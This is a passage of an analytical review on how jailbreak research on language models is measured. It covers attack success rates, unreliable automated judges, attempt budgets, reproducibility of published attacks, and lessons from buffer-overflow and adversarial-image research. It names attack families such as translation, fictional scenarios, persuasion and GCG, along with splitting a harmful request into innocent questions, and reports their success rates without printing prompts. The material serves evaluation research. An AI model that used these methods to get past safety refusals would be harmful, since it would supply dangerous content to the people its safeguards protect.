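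Every part of the formula is hard to apply to language models. The set *C*(*x*) has no natural limit. Researchers needed one for images because replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. But a chatbot should not explain how to build a bomb no matter what the user types, so an attack can use any input, including role-play, very long inputs and strings of gibberish.

Without a limit on inputs, it is hard to define an attack. A user who supplies a harmful passage and gets the model to repeat it has obtained harmful output without exposing a meaningful weakness. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is no clear universal standard for which inputs count as valid or novel attacks. This makes Rando's own advice hard to follow, because it requires researchers to tell a new vulnerability from an old one.

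The most damaging input is also harder to find with text than with images. With an image, a program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's error, then adjust every pixel in the direction that increases it. Text can't be changed by such small amounts. Harm also has no formula, so researchers use a stand-in, such as the probability that the response opens by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as extremely inefficient and close to random.

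This also hurts defenders, who cannot automatically generate strong attacks to test against. Instead, they train models on attacks that have already worked, simulate attacks on a model's internal state, add external classifiers, or randomly alter the input. No one can calculate how much security any of these methods provides.

The measure *d* is the next difficulty. Many automated judges count any response that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. A defence whose output filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly, because both miss the same harmful responses. Using non-experts as judges does not solve the problem, since they struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. A defence must also leave the model useful, because nobody would want a model that is safe only because it refuses everything, and no single test measures general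 usefulness.

Companies update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a jailbreak experiment may be testing a different system.

These difficulties help explain why a paper that reports a gain of five points can teach so little, since the gain may come from the judge or from an unannounced update. But the difficulties are also a reason to want better attacks. If automated search is as poor as Rando and colleagues say, the lower bound on the worst case is much too low, and a big advance in search would improve every evaluation that used it. A strict reading of Rando's post would discourage such an advance because it would exploit no new vulnerability. The post makes more sense as a warning against small gains than as a case against stronger attacks in general.

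### Is it true that there has been no progress?

The 2025 version had a milder title, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, but the case study of jailbreaks in the 2026 version cites nothing published after 2024, even for the claim that human experts beat automated search. The text is also more cautious than the new title. Rando and colleagues warn in the abstract that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress", and they grant that newer models are probably harder to attack than their predecessors.

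They discuss this apparent progress as one of four alternative views. They answer that developers have reduced typical failures but have barely improved worst-case robustness, and that rare successful attacks will matter more as models become more capable. They add that nobody can track progress properly without reliable evaluations, which is a good reason to doubt both claims of progress and the claim that there has been none.

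Asking only whether a model can be jailbroken also hides how much effort the jailbreak takes. A model that a beginner can jailbreak in ten minutes and a model that takes a team of experts a month both fail in the worst case, but most people would prefer the second. Anthropic claims this sort of improvement for Fable 5, saying that testers spent thousands of hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Outsiders cannot easily verify that claim, which is the part of the problem that Rando and colleagues emphasise.

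A second view is that layers of protection around a model may be enough, even if the model itself can still be jailbroken. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems have protected users, but object that complicated and secret systems prevent rigorous testing. They point to earlier cases in computer security where keeping researchers out led to serious breaches.

Others argue that jailbreaks are an easier problem than fooling image classifiers. A classifier must label guacamole correctly and never label a cat as guacamole, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that it is hard to define what a model must never say, because the same knowledge can take many forms. For example, an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. They also doubt defences that look for warning signs in a model's internal representations,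 because comparable detectors for altered images eventually failed against new attacks.

The remaining view is that research looks messier because it has turned to real security. Limits on pixel changes were an artificial exercise. Researchers could have invented similar exercises for language models, such as allowing the attacker to add only a few words, but they mostly chose to study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues do not really dispute this. They think that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even when "harmful" has no exact definition, but that narrow, precisely defined problems are more likely to lead to scientific understanding.

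### Smaller problems with clearer answers

Schwinn and colleagues develop that last idea into a programme. They reached a similar diagnosis to Rando and colleagues independently, at about the same time. They argue that researchers confuse what a model should refuse with whether its refusals hold up under attack. Some benchmarks, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some models have no rule against it and may do it without any attack. When a benchmark combines this with other harms in a single score, a difference in what models are designed to refuse looks like a difference in robustness.

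Critics recommend testing one narrow behaviour at a time. A program can detect slurs much more reliably than harm in general, so a benchmark that asks only whether an attack makes the model use slurs relies less on a fallible judge. The "purple" experiment took the same approach with an even simpler rule. Narrow tests also expose researchers to less disturbing material.

Another suggestion is to train a model to keep a secret, such as a key, unless it receives a specific hidden input. Researchers would then compete to extract the secret. When an attack on an ordinary model fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. Here the researchers would know that a successful input exists, so they could attribute a failure to the attack. The hidden input couldn't be as random as a good password, though, because then no search could find it and every attack would look equally bad.

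Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to spend less effort on breaking the latest commercial models and more on open models that anyone can test again later. They point out that even small open models remain hard to make robust, so there is plenty to study. They suggest that companies give researchers access to fixed versions of commercial models for a guaranteed period.

They share Rando's worry about ImageNet, and blame the poor record of earlier robustness research partly on a fixation with benchmark numbers. They still call for public leaderboards, because testing under common conditions would give a reported gain some meaning. But leaderboards could also encourage people to chase small gains.

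In image research, independent teams broke more than 50 published defences with adaptive attacks. Schwinn and colleagues thought this was unlikely to happen again with language models, because the experiments cost so much more and few people would have the resources or the incentive to run them. That prediction already looks doubtful, since the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, suggest that some researchers have both.

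The main objection to their programme, which they raise themselves, is that simple problems can lead researchers away from real ones. Defences that protected image classifiers against tiny pixel changes failed against changes of colour, different weather and stickers placed on objects. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot has to get past input filters, output filters and account monitoring as well as the model, and a test on the model alone leaves out those other defences. Filters may even make the practical problem easier than it was for images, since a program can check the meaning of a chatbot's response, while a classifier's one-word label gave it little to check. Models also change so fast that a solution to a small problem may be obsolete by the time it is ready.

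Schwinn and colleagues give an example that counts against their own proposal and, to some extent, against Rando's. In 2024, researchers experimenting with real models found that simple rewordings of harmful requests could get past the refusals of most leading models. Automated attacks had not revealed this, and no narrow benchmark would have prompted the experiments. A proposal for the project would have sounded like one more variation in phrasing, and a researcher who followed Rando's advice might well have dropped it.

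## Do reported success rates show that a new attack is better?

Rando objects that a few extra points of attack success rate (ASR) are uninteresting. Several recent studies raise a more basic doubt about whether the extra points are real. A higher score for a new attack is informative only if the old and new attacks' scores measure the same thing accurately enough to detect the difference.

### What the percentage counts

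Suppose a test contains *n* harmful requests, and the attack may draw up to *K* responses for each. Let *P*ᵢ be the *i*-th request and *R*ᵢₜ the target model's response to it on attempt *t*. The judge *J* returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The usual definition, which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out in slightly different notation, is then:

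ASR(*J*, *K*) = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ [ the maximum of *J*(*R*ᵢₜ, *P*ᵢ) over *t* ≤ *K* ]

The maximum is 1 if the judge accepts at least one response to a request, so the ASR is the share of requests, not responses, for which the attack succeeds. An attack that works once in a hundred tries on every request can score 100 per cent, the same as an attack that works on every try.

The number depends on the judge, the attempt budget and the target model as well as on the attack. The budget is the easiest of these to work out. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, and at least one succeeds with probability:

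1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

The same attack has a higher success rate when it is allowed more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60 per cent for 90 attempts and about 98 per cent for 400.

Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly, since some requests are harder than others and many attacks use failed attempts to improve later ones. In one of Nguyen's experiments, an attack that used fictional scenarios succeeded on 32 per cent of requests with one response each and, without any change to its wording, on 66 per cent with five. The second figure would have been about 85 per cent if every request had had the same 32 per cent chance on each response. It was probably lower because the attack almost never worked on some requests.

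### How the judge changes the result

Keyword matching, the early method, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it does not measure whether the response was useful to the person asking. In 2024 Souly, Lu and colleagues published StrongREJECT, an automated judge designed to check this. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, summarises their finding that many attacks with high reported success rates were "empty", meaning that the models did not refuse but gave answers with little real content.

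StrongREJECT has a language model decide whether the response is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With *s* and *c* for the two ratings, the score is:

*z* = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

A refusal scores zero. A response that doesn't refuse also scores zero if it gets the lowest rating for both specificity and convincingness, although keyword matching would count it as a full success. A response rated 4 on one and 3 on the other scores 0.625.

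Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench, a set that many jailbreak papers share. They judged the results by keyword matching, with a classifier trained on human preferences, and with the model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. For the last of these, they counted a score above 0.5 as a success. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were:

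| Attack family | Keyword matching (%) | Trained classifier (%) | StrongREJECT instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Rephrasing by a second model | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Optimised strings (GCG) | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Genetic search | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
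| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Examples placed before the request | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranked first under two of the judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses didn't help with the request, though they contained no refusal phrase.

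The judges differ in how they rank the attacks as well as in how strict they are. Persuasion came seventh under keyword matching and first under the StrongREJECT instructions. The fictional scenarios had no successes under the trained classifier but a 37.3 per cent success rate under the StrongREJECT instructions. As Nguyen and colleagues say, the judges may be using different definitions of success, and without independent labels for the responses nobody can tell which of them is wrong.

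The study has other limits. Nobody had checked Qwen3-30B against human labels for this task, and the same model helped to write the persuasion prompts, which may have favoured the attack that ranked first. Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023. The researchers ran the main experiment only once, and their records do not fully specify which responses each judge received. With 50 requests, each success changes the rate by two percentage points, and a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. The results are therefore good evidence that the choice of judge can decide the ranking, but only weak evidence about which attack is best.

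### How the attempt budget changes the result

In the main experiment on Vicuna, repeated rewriting scored 64 per cent under the StrongREJECT instructions and the fictional scenarios scored 32. But rewriting was allowed up to 25 responses per request, spread over five separate searches, and the fictional scenarios only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five responses per request, the fictional scenarios rose to 66 per cent and rewriting fell to 16. The fictional scenarios went from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead.

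The change in budget may not explain the whole reversal, because rewriting also went from five searches to one, which left it with fewer starting points as well as fewer attempts. Rewriting also uses more compute for the same number of responses, since it makes extra calls to a model to revise and check its prompts.

The researchers also tested Llama 2 with repeated requests and no attack. They sent it the same 50 requests in their original wording, 100 times each, at the software's default level of randomness. In the main experiment, with one response per request, no judge had counted any unmodified request as a success on this model. With 100 responses, the ASR was 100 per cent by keyword matching, 80 per cent by the trained classifier and 50 per cent under the StrongREJECT instructions. The researchers also read the responses informally and put the ASR at about 42 per cent. Some of the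 supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

A paper that allowed 100 attempts and used keyword matching could therefore have reported a perfect score for an attack that left every request unchanged. At least some of the successes look real, which is a safety problem because a model that refuses once may still comply if someone repeats the request.

### When two success rates can be compared

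Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of some underlying quantity, the way a survey estimates public opinion. They say that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately estimates its quantity (measurement validity).

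Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak researchers quite often make incoherent comparisons, which they liken to calling a new medical treatment better because more patients survived for two years on it than survived for three years on the old one.

Their main example is a 2023 paper that reported an attack success rate of 89 per cent for a new method on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31 per cent for GCG. The new method varied the settings that control how the model generates text. For each request, the researchers tried 49 settings, generated eight responses with each, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392. GCG got one response per request. If a request has even a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

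Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses under every setting. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed at roughly 20 per cent, except under the most random settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 would succeed rose with randomness. More randomness gave many requests a small chance of success instead of almost none, and small chances add up over 49 tries. Other requests became less likely to succeed, which kept the average roughly steady. The original comparison therefore could not settle which attack is better, though these results don't prove that GCG is.

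Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks beat repeating the plain request. An earlier study had compared 17 attacks on 160 requests, allowing about 50 attempts each for the attacks but only one for the no-attack baseline. Chouldechova's team sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random, and got an ASR of 83 per cent. In the earlier study, the best attack had scored 88 per cent on that model and most of the others below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But an attack that draws many responses should at least have to beat the same number of plain requests.

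The choice of requests accounts for part of that 83 per cent. Many of the 160 requests are hardly harmful, such as one that asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues consider one a clear violation, seven borderline and two permitted. A model that answers a permitted question has not failed, so filling a test set with such questions raises every attack's score without measuring safety.

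### Why judge errors do not cancel out

Scoring two attacks with the same flawed judge gives a fair comparison only if the judge makes the same errors on both.

Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge counts, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, a paper will then report:

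ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two target models. Suppose an attack really succeeds on 50 of 100 requests against each model, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On model A, the judge marks 38 of the 50 real successes and 8 of the 50 failures as successes, for an ASR of 46 per cent. On model B, it marks 45 of the real successes and 15 of the failures as successes, for an ASR of 60 per cent. Model B looks 14 points easier to attack, even though the attack succeeds equally often on both.

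The same thing can happen with two attacks on one model. For instance, attacks that add strings of gibberish may produce more confused responses that a judge mistakes for real help. A researcher who knew the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for each attack could calculate the attack's true success rate, α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), from its reported success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues say that jailbreak studies rarely report these rates separately for each target.

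A judge's false positives inflate the attack success rate (ASR) more when an attack makes many attempts per request. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of failed responses, and the errors are independent. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack that draws 50 responses per request and never succeeds will still have an ASR of about 39.5 per cent. A judge that seems very accurate on single responses can therefore be nearly useless for evaluating an attack that samples many responses.

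None of this affects papers that only want to prove that a weakness exists, which Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt.

### How accurate are the judges?

Several studies from 2026 compared automated judges with human labels, and their results vary a good deal.

Gao tested four judges on 596 responses that people had already labelled. One was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful responses. It found 97 per cent of the real successes, and 84 per cent of the responses it flagged were real successes. The other three were small general-purpose models that Gao instructed to act as judges. When they flagged a response they were usually right, but they found only 65, 17 and 6 per cent of the real successes.

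These error rates imply very different success rates for the same 596 responses. People judged about 45 per cent harmful. The classifier would label about 53 per cent harmful, and the three general-purpose models about 36, 8 and 3 per cent. Gao used models with only three to seven billion parameters and did not try to improve the instructions, so larger judges may do much better. But the gap between 53 and 3 per cent is far bigger than most improvements that attack papers report.

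*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found a similar weakness in plain language-model judges. On StrongREJECT's human-labelled responses, of which 21 per cent were real successes, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.58 depending on the model. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are real successes with the share of real successes that the judge flags, and a perfect judge scores 1. Because most of the responses were not real successes, even a poor judge can have a small average error on this set by almost never declaring a success.

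More structured judges do better. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common judges on two labelled sets, using the same underlying language model for the five that need one. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best, agreeing with people on 92 and 95 per cent of the responses. StrongREJECT came second, with 90 and 93 per cent. Each labelled set came from a team that had also built one of the judges, but JADES scored highest on both sets, so a set that favoured its own team's judge is a less likely explanation for the result.

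JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did worse. On the compilers' set of 330 responses, which excluded outright refusals, it agreed with people 85.5 per cent of the time, but only 64.7 per cent of the responses it flagged were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses when there were 73 real successes, so the success rate it produced was off by less than four percentage points. But about 30 of those 85 were wrong, and it missed roughly 18 real successes. These errors happened to offset each other, and there is no reason to expect that for every attack.

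The bleakest results are in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), co-written by Schwinn, which tested plain requests and four kinds of attack on four open models. People then labelled 6,642 responses that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had counted as harmful. The paper reports that people agreed 1,437 were harmful. That is 22 per cent, but the paper prints 78 per cent beside it, so one of the figures must be a mistake. The lower share fits the paper's remark that responses became rarer as the harm rating rose.

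On a balanced selection of these responses, other widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Every response in the set had already convinced one judge, and the researchers left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise, so the result doesn't show that judges are right only half the time in ordinary use. It is more worrying for attacks that keep sampling until a judge approves. The researchers found that false positives accounted for an especially large part of the success of one such method, which drew up to 10,000 responses per request.

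Results on newer models are more reassuring, though errors still vary by model and subject. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a combination of three judges agreed with human labels on 89 per cent of 600 jailbreak attempts. The combination wrongly counted 4.6 per cent of failures as successes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and under 3 per cent for every other model. It missed 33 per cent of real successes on biology requests but 11.4 per cent on cyber ones. So if one paper tests mostly biology requests and another mostly cyber requests, the second paper's attack may look stronger when it isn't. The human labellers were experienced at attacking models but were not experts in the subjects.

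Human labelling is often limited too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) calibrated its judges on 859 labelled responses from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 systems. Nine people independently labelled the first 40 responses to measure their agreement, and one person labelled the rest.

Studies also define success differently. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. StrongREJECT's ratings are meant to measure how useful the answer is. Either definition is defensible, but an attack that gets a model to produce confident nonsense will succeed under the first and may fail under the second.

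### When the same attack stops working

A jailbreak that works once may fail the next time, because both the target model and the judge can give different answers to the same input. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four attacks on five models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It compared the usual rule, which counts an attack as successful after one harmful verdict, with a rule that required ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in every set-up. The strongest attack's rate fell from 96 to 80 per cent.

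The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from the judge, so they concluded that the judge's inconsistency had caused all of it. An inconsistent judge is easier to fix than one that is consistently wrong.

The attacks ranked in the same order under both rules, which gives some support to comparisons within a single, carefully controlled study. But the evidence is slight, because the test used only ten requests and one changed verdict on one run shifted the success rate by ten points. The result also doesn't show whether comparisons across papers are reliable, since one team may require a single verdict and another several.

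### Weak targets and weak comparison attacks

Even a perfect judge would not help much if the target model were too easy to break. In Nguyen's experiment, according to the StrongREJECT-style judge, Vicuna answered 24 per cent of the 50 requests with no attack and 34 per cent with GCG, a difference of only five requests.

The choice of target model can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. With the original budgets, rewriting succeeded more often than the fictional scenarios on Vicuna, by 64 to 32 per cent. The fictional scenarios succeeded more often on Llama 2, by 30 to 0 per cent, and on Qwen3, by 50 to 4 per cent.

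*Jailbreak Foundry* gives a wider view of which models researchers target. It used language-model agents to rebuild 30 attacks, counting variants, from papers dated October 2023 to December 2025. For each paper, it took the main result for the most recent OpenAI GPT model the paper tested, if any. The target was GPT-4 or GPT-4o in 28 of the 30 cases. Seven of the attacks date from the last three months of 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5, but six of those targeted GPT-4o and the other targeted GPT-4.1.

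GPT-4o is an easy model to attack. When the researchers ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge, the average ASR was 74.5 per cent on GPT-4o, 29.5 on GPT-5.1 and 9.1 on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, every attack scored at least 50 per cent, so testing on a model like that does little to distinguish strong attacks from weak ones.

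The figures support the critics' complaint that high success rates often come from weak targets. Using an older model is still understandable, because experiments take months to publish and comparing results with earlier papers requires a model that those papers also used. Some of the 26 papers behind these attacks may also have tested newer models from other companies.

The comparison attack can be weak as well. In the 2023 study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, GCG was at a disadvantage because it got one response while its rival got 392. Researchers can also accidentally weaken an older attack by rebuilding it badly. *Jailbreak Foundry* tested this by having agents rebuild five attacks whose original code is public. The attacks had an average ASR of 66.5 per cent when the agents used only the papers, and 86.3 per cent when they could also consult the code. The original papers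 reported an average of 77.0 per cent. One attack gained 48.6 points with the code, which mostly supplied details that the papers left out, such as default settings and the exact output format.

A new attack could score 72 per cent, beat a rebuilt rival at 66.5, and still be weaker than the rival as its inventors built it. This can happen without cheating, because researchers naturally spend more time getting their own method to work than someone else's. Five attacks are a small sample, though, chosen partly because several had shown large gains, and a careful human might rebuild them from the text better than the agents did.

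### Results that reproduce but cannot be compared

Despite these problems, *Jailbreak Foundry* suggests that most published success rates are not simply wrong. It ran each rebuilt attack under conditions as close as possible to the original paper's, with the same test set, target model and success criterion, and where feasible the same judge. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 points higher than the published figures.

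That average understates the differences because gains and losses cancel out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it. The average difference, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points, slightly more than the 5-point gain that Rando describes as typical of an incremental paper. If rebuilding an attack can easily move its score by that much, a five-point gain over someone else's published figure is not good evidence of a better attack.

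The procedure also raised the average. If a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the published figure, the researchers had a second agent try to find and fix the problem. They did nothing comparable when an attack scored too high. Six attacks went through this step and five improved. Without it, the average would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below the published figures instead of just above them, which is still close enough that it doesn't overturn the finding.

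Scores that are too high are also a problem. The largest gap above a published figure was 20 points, for an attack to which the agents had added stronger retries and other improvements. In a sense, they had built a better attack than the one in the paper. Matching success rates also don't prove that two programs work in the same way, though the researchers checked the mechanisms separately.

Success rates can be reproducible without being comparable. A 2023 paper on rephrasing by a second model reported 62 per cent on GPT-4 with requests from AdvBench. A 2024 paper on a simpler kind of rewording reported 88 per cent on GPT-4o with requests from JailbreakBench. *Jailbreak Foundry* reproduced both results fairly closely, at 64 and 83.9 per cent. But the two attacks were tested on different models with different requests, and they search for prompts in different ways. Any of these differences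 could explain the 26-point gap between the original figures. In Chouldechova's terms, the two figures may be valid measurements of different things.

### Do newer attacks beat older ones?

In *Jailbreak Foundry*'s table, the average reported ASR rises each year from 2023 to 2025, but the average for the rebuilt versions of the attacks rises only from 2023 to 2024. The reported averages are 64 per cent for the four attacks from 2023, 84 per cent for the eight from 2024 and 89 per cent for the 18 from 2025. The rebuilt versions average 66, 89 and 86 per cent.

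Neither set of averages compares the attacks fairly, because each paper used its own target and judge. Scores already close to 90 per cent also leave little room for a better attack to score higher. The flat result for 2025 could mean that attacks stopped improving, or that the targets were too easy for an improvement to show.

The grid of 30 attacks on ten models removes some of these differences, since it tests every attack on the same requests with the same judge, GPT-4o. But each attack runs with the default settings from its own paper, so some draw many more responses than others.

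*Jailbreak Foundry* analyses the grid by type of attack, not by date, but some of the individual results it highlights are relevant. On GPT-5.1, two attacks from late 2023 scored zero, while two variants of an attack from October 2025 scored 94 and 90 per cent. A developer who had tested only the two older attacks would have seen a model that looked completely robust. This is the study's strongest evidence that at least some newer attacks exploit weaknesses that older ones do not.

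Newer attacks do not always score higher, however. An attack from June 2025 also scored zero on GPT-5.1, while one from October 2024 scored 78 per cent. Which attack is better also depends on the model. The variant that scored 94 per cent on GPT-5.1 scored zero on GPT-OSS-120B, where an attack from February 2025 reached 82 per cent.

The ranking of whole families of attacks also changes with the target. On GPT-4, attacks that use the target's responses to improve the next attempt had an average ASR of 71.5 per cent, against 45.0 for attacks that try many random variations. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with 26.8 per cent for attacks that use the responses and 50.9 for those that try random variations. A single ranking by average success rate would hide this reversal, and a defender who chose an attack from the top of it could pick the wrong one for their system.

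These figures support Rando's critics better than the rising success rates do. Some newer attacks break a model that resisted older ones, which is useful to know even if they work by familiar means. But the researchers highlighted extreme results because they were striking, and such results cannot show whether newer attacks are stronger in general. A fair test would give every attack the same budget, compare each one with plain repeated requests, and sort all 300 results by the date of the attack.

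## Did earlier waves of attack research pay off?

The history of other fields that produced long runs of attack papers offers another way to judge jailbreak research. Rando compares jailbreaks to buffer overflows, a common flaw in ordinary software. Carlini, who has spent years breaking defences for image classifiers, presents that field as a warning. A more recent case is membership inference on language models, for which researchers proposed at least ten new attacks in 2024.

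### Buffer overflows

A buffer is a block of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as a name the user types. Programs written in C or C++ often don't check whether the data fits. Data that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the code the program will run next. An attacker who overwrites that address can take over the program.

In 1996 Elias Levy, writing as Aleph One, explained how to exploit buffer overflows in an article called "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit". Rando claims in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* that security researchers did not then write hundreds of academic papers that each presented another buffer overflow. In his account, the contributions that mattered were defences against overflows and fundamentally new ways to exploit them.

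*Memory Errors*, a history by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues (2012), largely supports him. In 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer released a change to Linux that stopped the computer from running code stored on the stack, the area of memory that Levy's attack used. A few months later he showed how to get around his own defence with return-into-libc, an attack that sent the program to code already in its standard library, so the attacker did not need to supply any.

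In 1998 Crispin Cowan and colleagues proposed the stack canary, a hard-to-guess value placed next to the return address. An overflow that reaches the address normally changes the canary first, and the program then shuts down. In 2001 the PaX Team introduced address space layout randomisation, which moves parts of a program to unpredictable places in memory so that attackers don't know which addresses to use. Attackers learned to get around this by first making the program leak an address. In 2005 researchers proposed control-flow integrity, which checks that each jump in a running program goes to a destination the program's design allows.

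Each of these was a new idea, as Rando says. *Beyond Stack Smashing* (Pincus and Baker, 2004) likewise describes three general families of exploit that overturned earlier assumptions about overflows. But some of the new ideas grew out of small steps. After return-into-libc, Solar Designer strengthened his defence and another programmer got around it. In 2005 Sebastian Krahmer reused short snippets of library code where earlier attackers had used whole functions. Others developed this into return-oriented programming, which chains snippets together to carry out almost any computation. A strict reviewer could have dismissed Krahmer's work as a variant of return-into-libc.

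Academic papers are also a poor measure of how much attack work people did. Levy's article appeared in *Phrack*, a hacker magazine, and Solar Designer and the PaX Team were not writing for academic conferences either. People recorded the many routine exploits elsewhere. CERT/CC is a US centre that collects reports of security flaws, and half of the alerts it issued from 1997 to March 2002 concerned buffer overflows, according to Linux Today's *developerworks countering buffer overflows*. An undated lecture slide, *Buffer Overflow*, puts the figure at 9 out of 12 advisories for one year and mentions many more reports on mailing lists.

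In October 1999, while writing a survey of buffer overflows, Cowan posted *Buffer Overflows and Remote Root Exploits* to Bugtraq, a security mailing list. He asked for a paper or statistic to confirm his impression that overflows accounted for a huge majority of attacks that gave outsiders full control of a machine. To count exploits, van der Veen and colleagues later used software, released as *memory-errors*, that downloads two public databases of vulnerabilities and exploits.

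So Rando seems to be right about the papers, but the field still relied on routine attack work. That work appeared in advisories, mailing-list posts and database entries, which academic reviewers did not have to review.

Those routine exploits were also useful because each one typically revealed a separate mistake in a particular program, which the vendor could then correct. Many jailbreak variants lack this use, since a new fictional scenario that gets past a chatbot's refusals does not reveal a line of code to fix.

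The history of buffer overflows also shows the risk of moving on too early. *WarGames in memory* (2013) paraphrases a member of a 1999 conference panel as saying that academics considered buffer overflows "a solved problem". They were solved in the sense that languages such as Java check the size of every buffer, but most existing software was in C. In 2001 the Code Red worm used an overflow to infect more than 300,000 computers. Two years later another worm, Slammer, disrupted cash machines and airline reservations.

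Van der Veen and colleagues report that as late as 2011, one expert reviewing for a leading security conference thought the problem of memory errors was mostly solved, while another doubted that the research had been useful. Reports of new memory errors had been falling since 2007, but the number of exploits had not. Academics can lose interest in a weakness well before attackers do. Rando could reply that people needed defences in those years, and that more papers on routine overflows would not have stopped either worm.

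Buffer overflows differ from jailbreaks mainly in having an exact definition. An overflow is a write outside the buffer, so a complete fix exists for anyone willing to accept slower programs or rewrite old ones. Partial defences also combine well. CS 161's *Mitigating Memory-Safety Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of a university textbook, explains that several together can force an attacker to find several flaws in the same program. Layers of filters around a chatbot may have a similar effect, but nobody has a test for harmful answers as exact as checking whether a write fits in its buffer.

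### Adversarial images

Research on fooling image classifiers had clear rules and an unusually large literature. In a talk from about 2024, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that researchers had written more than nine thousand papers on it in ten years and made very limited progress. That total includes defences and other work as well as attacks. Two of the most influential papers tested other people's defences.

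In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. An attacker normally follows the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless. Some added a step with no gradient, some added randomness, and others put the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Altered images that fooled the model still existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them.

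Athalye and colleagues found a way around each obstacle. Where a step had no gradient, they used the gradient of a similar, smoother function. They dealt with randomness by averaging over many random draws, and with long chains of computation by restating the problem in different variables. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" was valuable because, besides listing broken defences, it explained a common cause of failure and gave later researchers signs to look for. For example, if random guessing finds images that fool the model but a gradient attack misses them, or if allowing larger changes to the image does not help the attacker, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons rather than because the defence works.

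The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against itself. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and δ a change of at most ε to each pixel. With *F* for the model, θ for its weights and ℓ for the size of its error, the aim is to find:

θ\* = the θ that minimises the average, over the training images, of [ the maximum of ℓ(*F*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) over allowed δ ]

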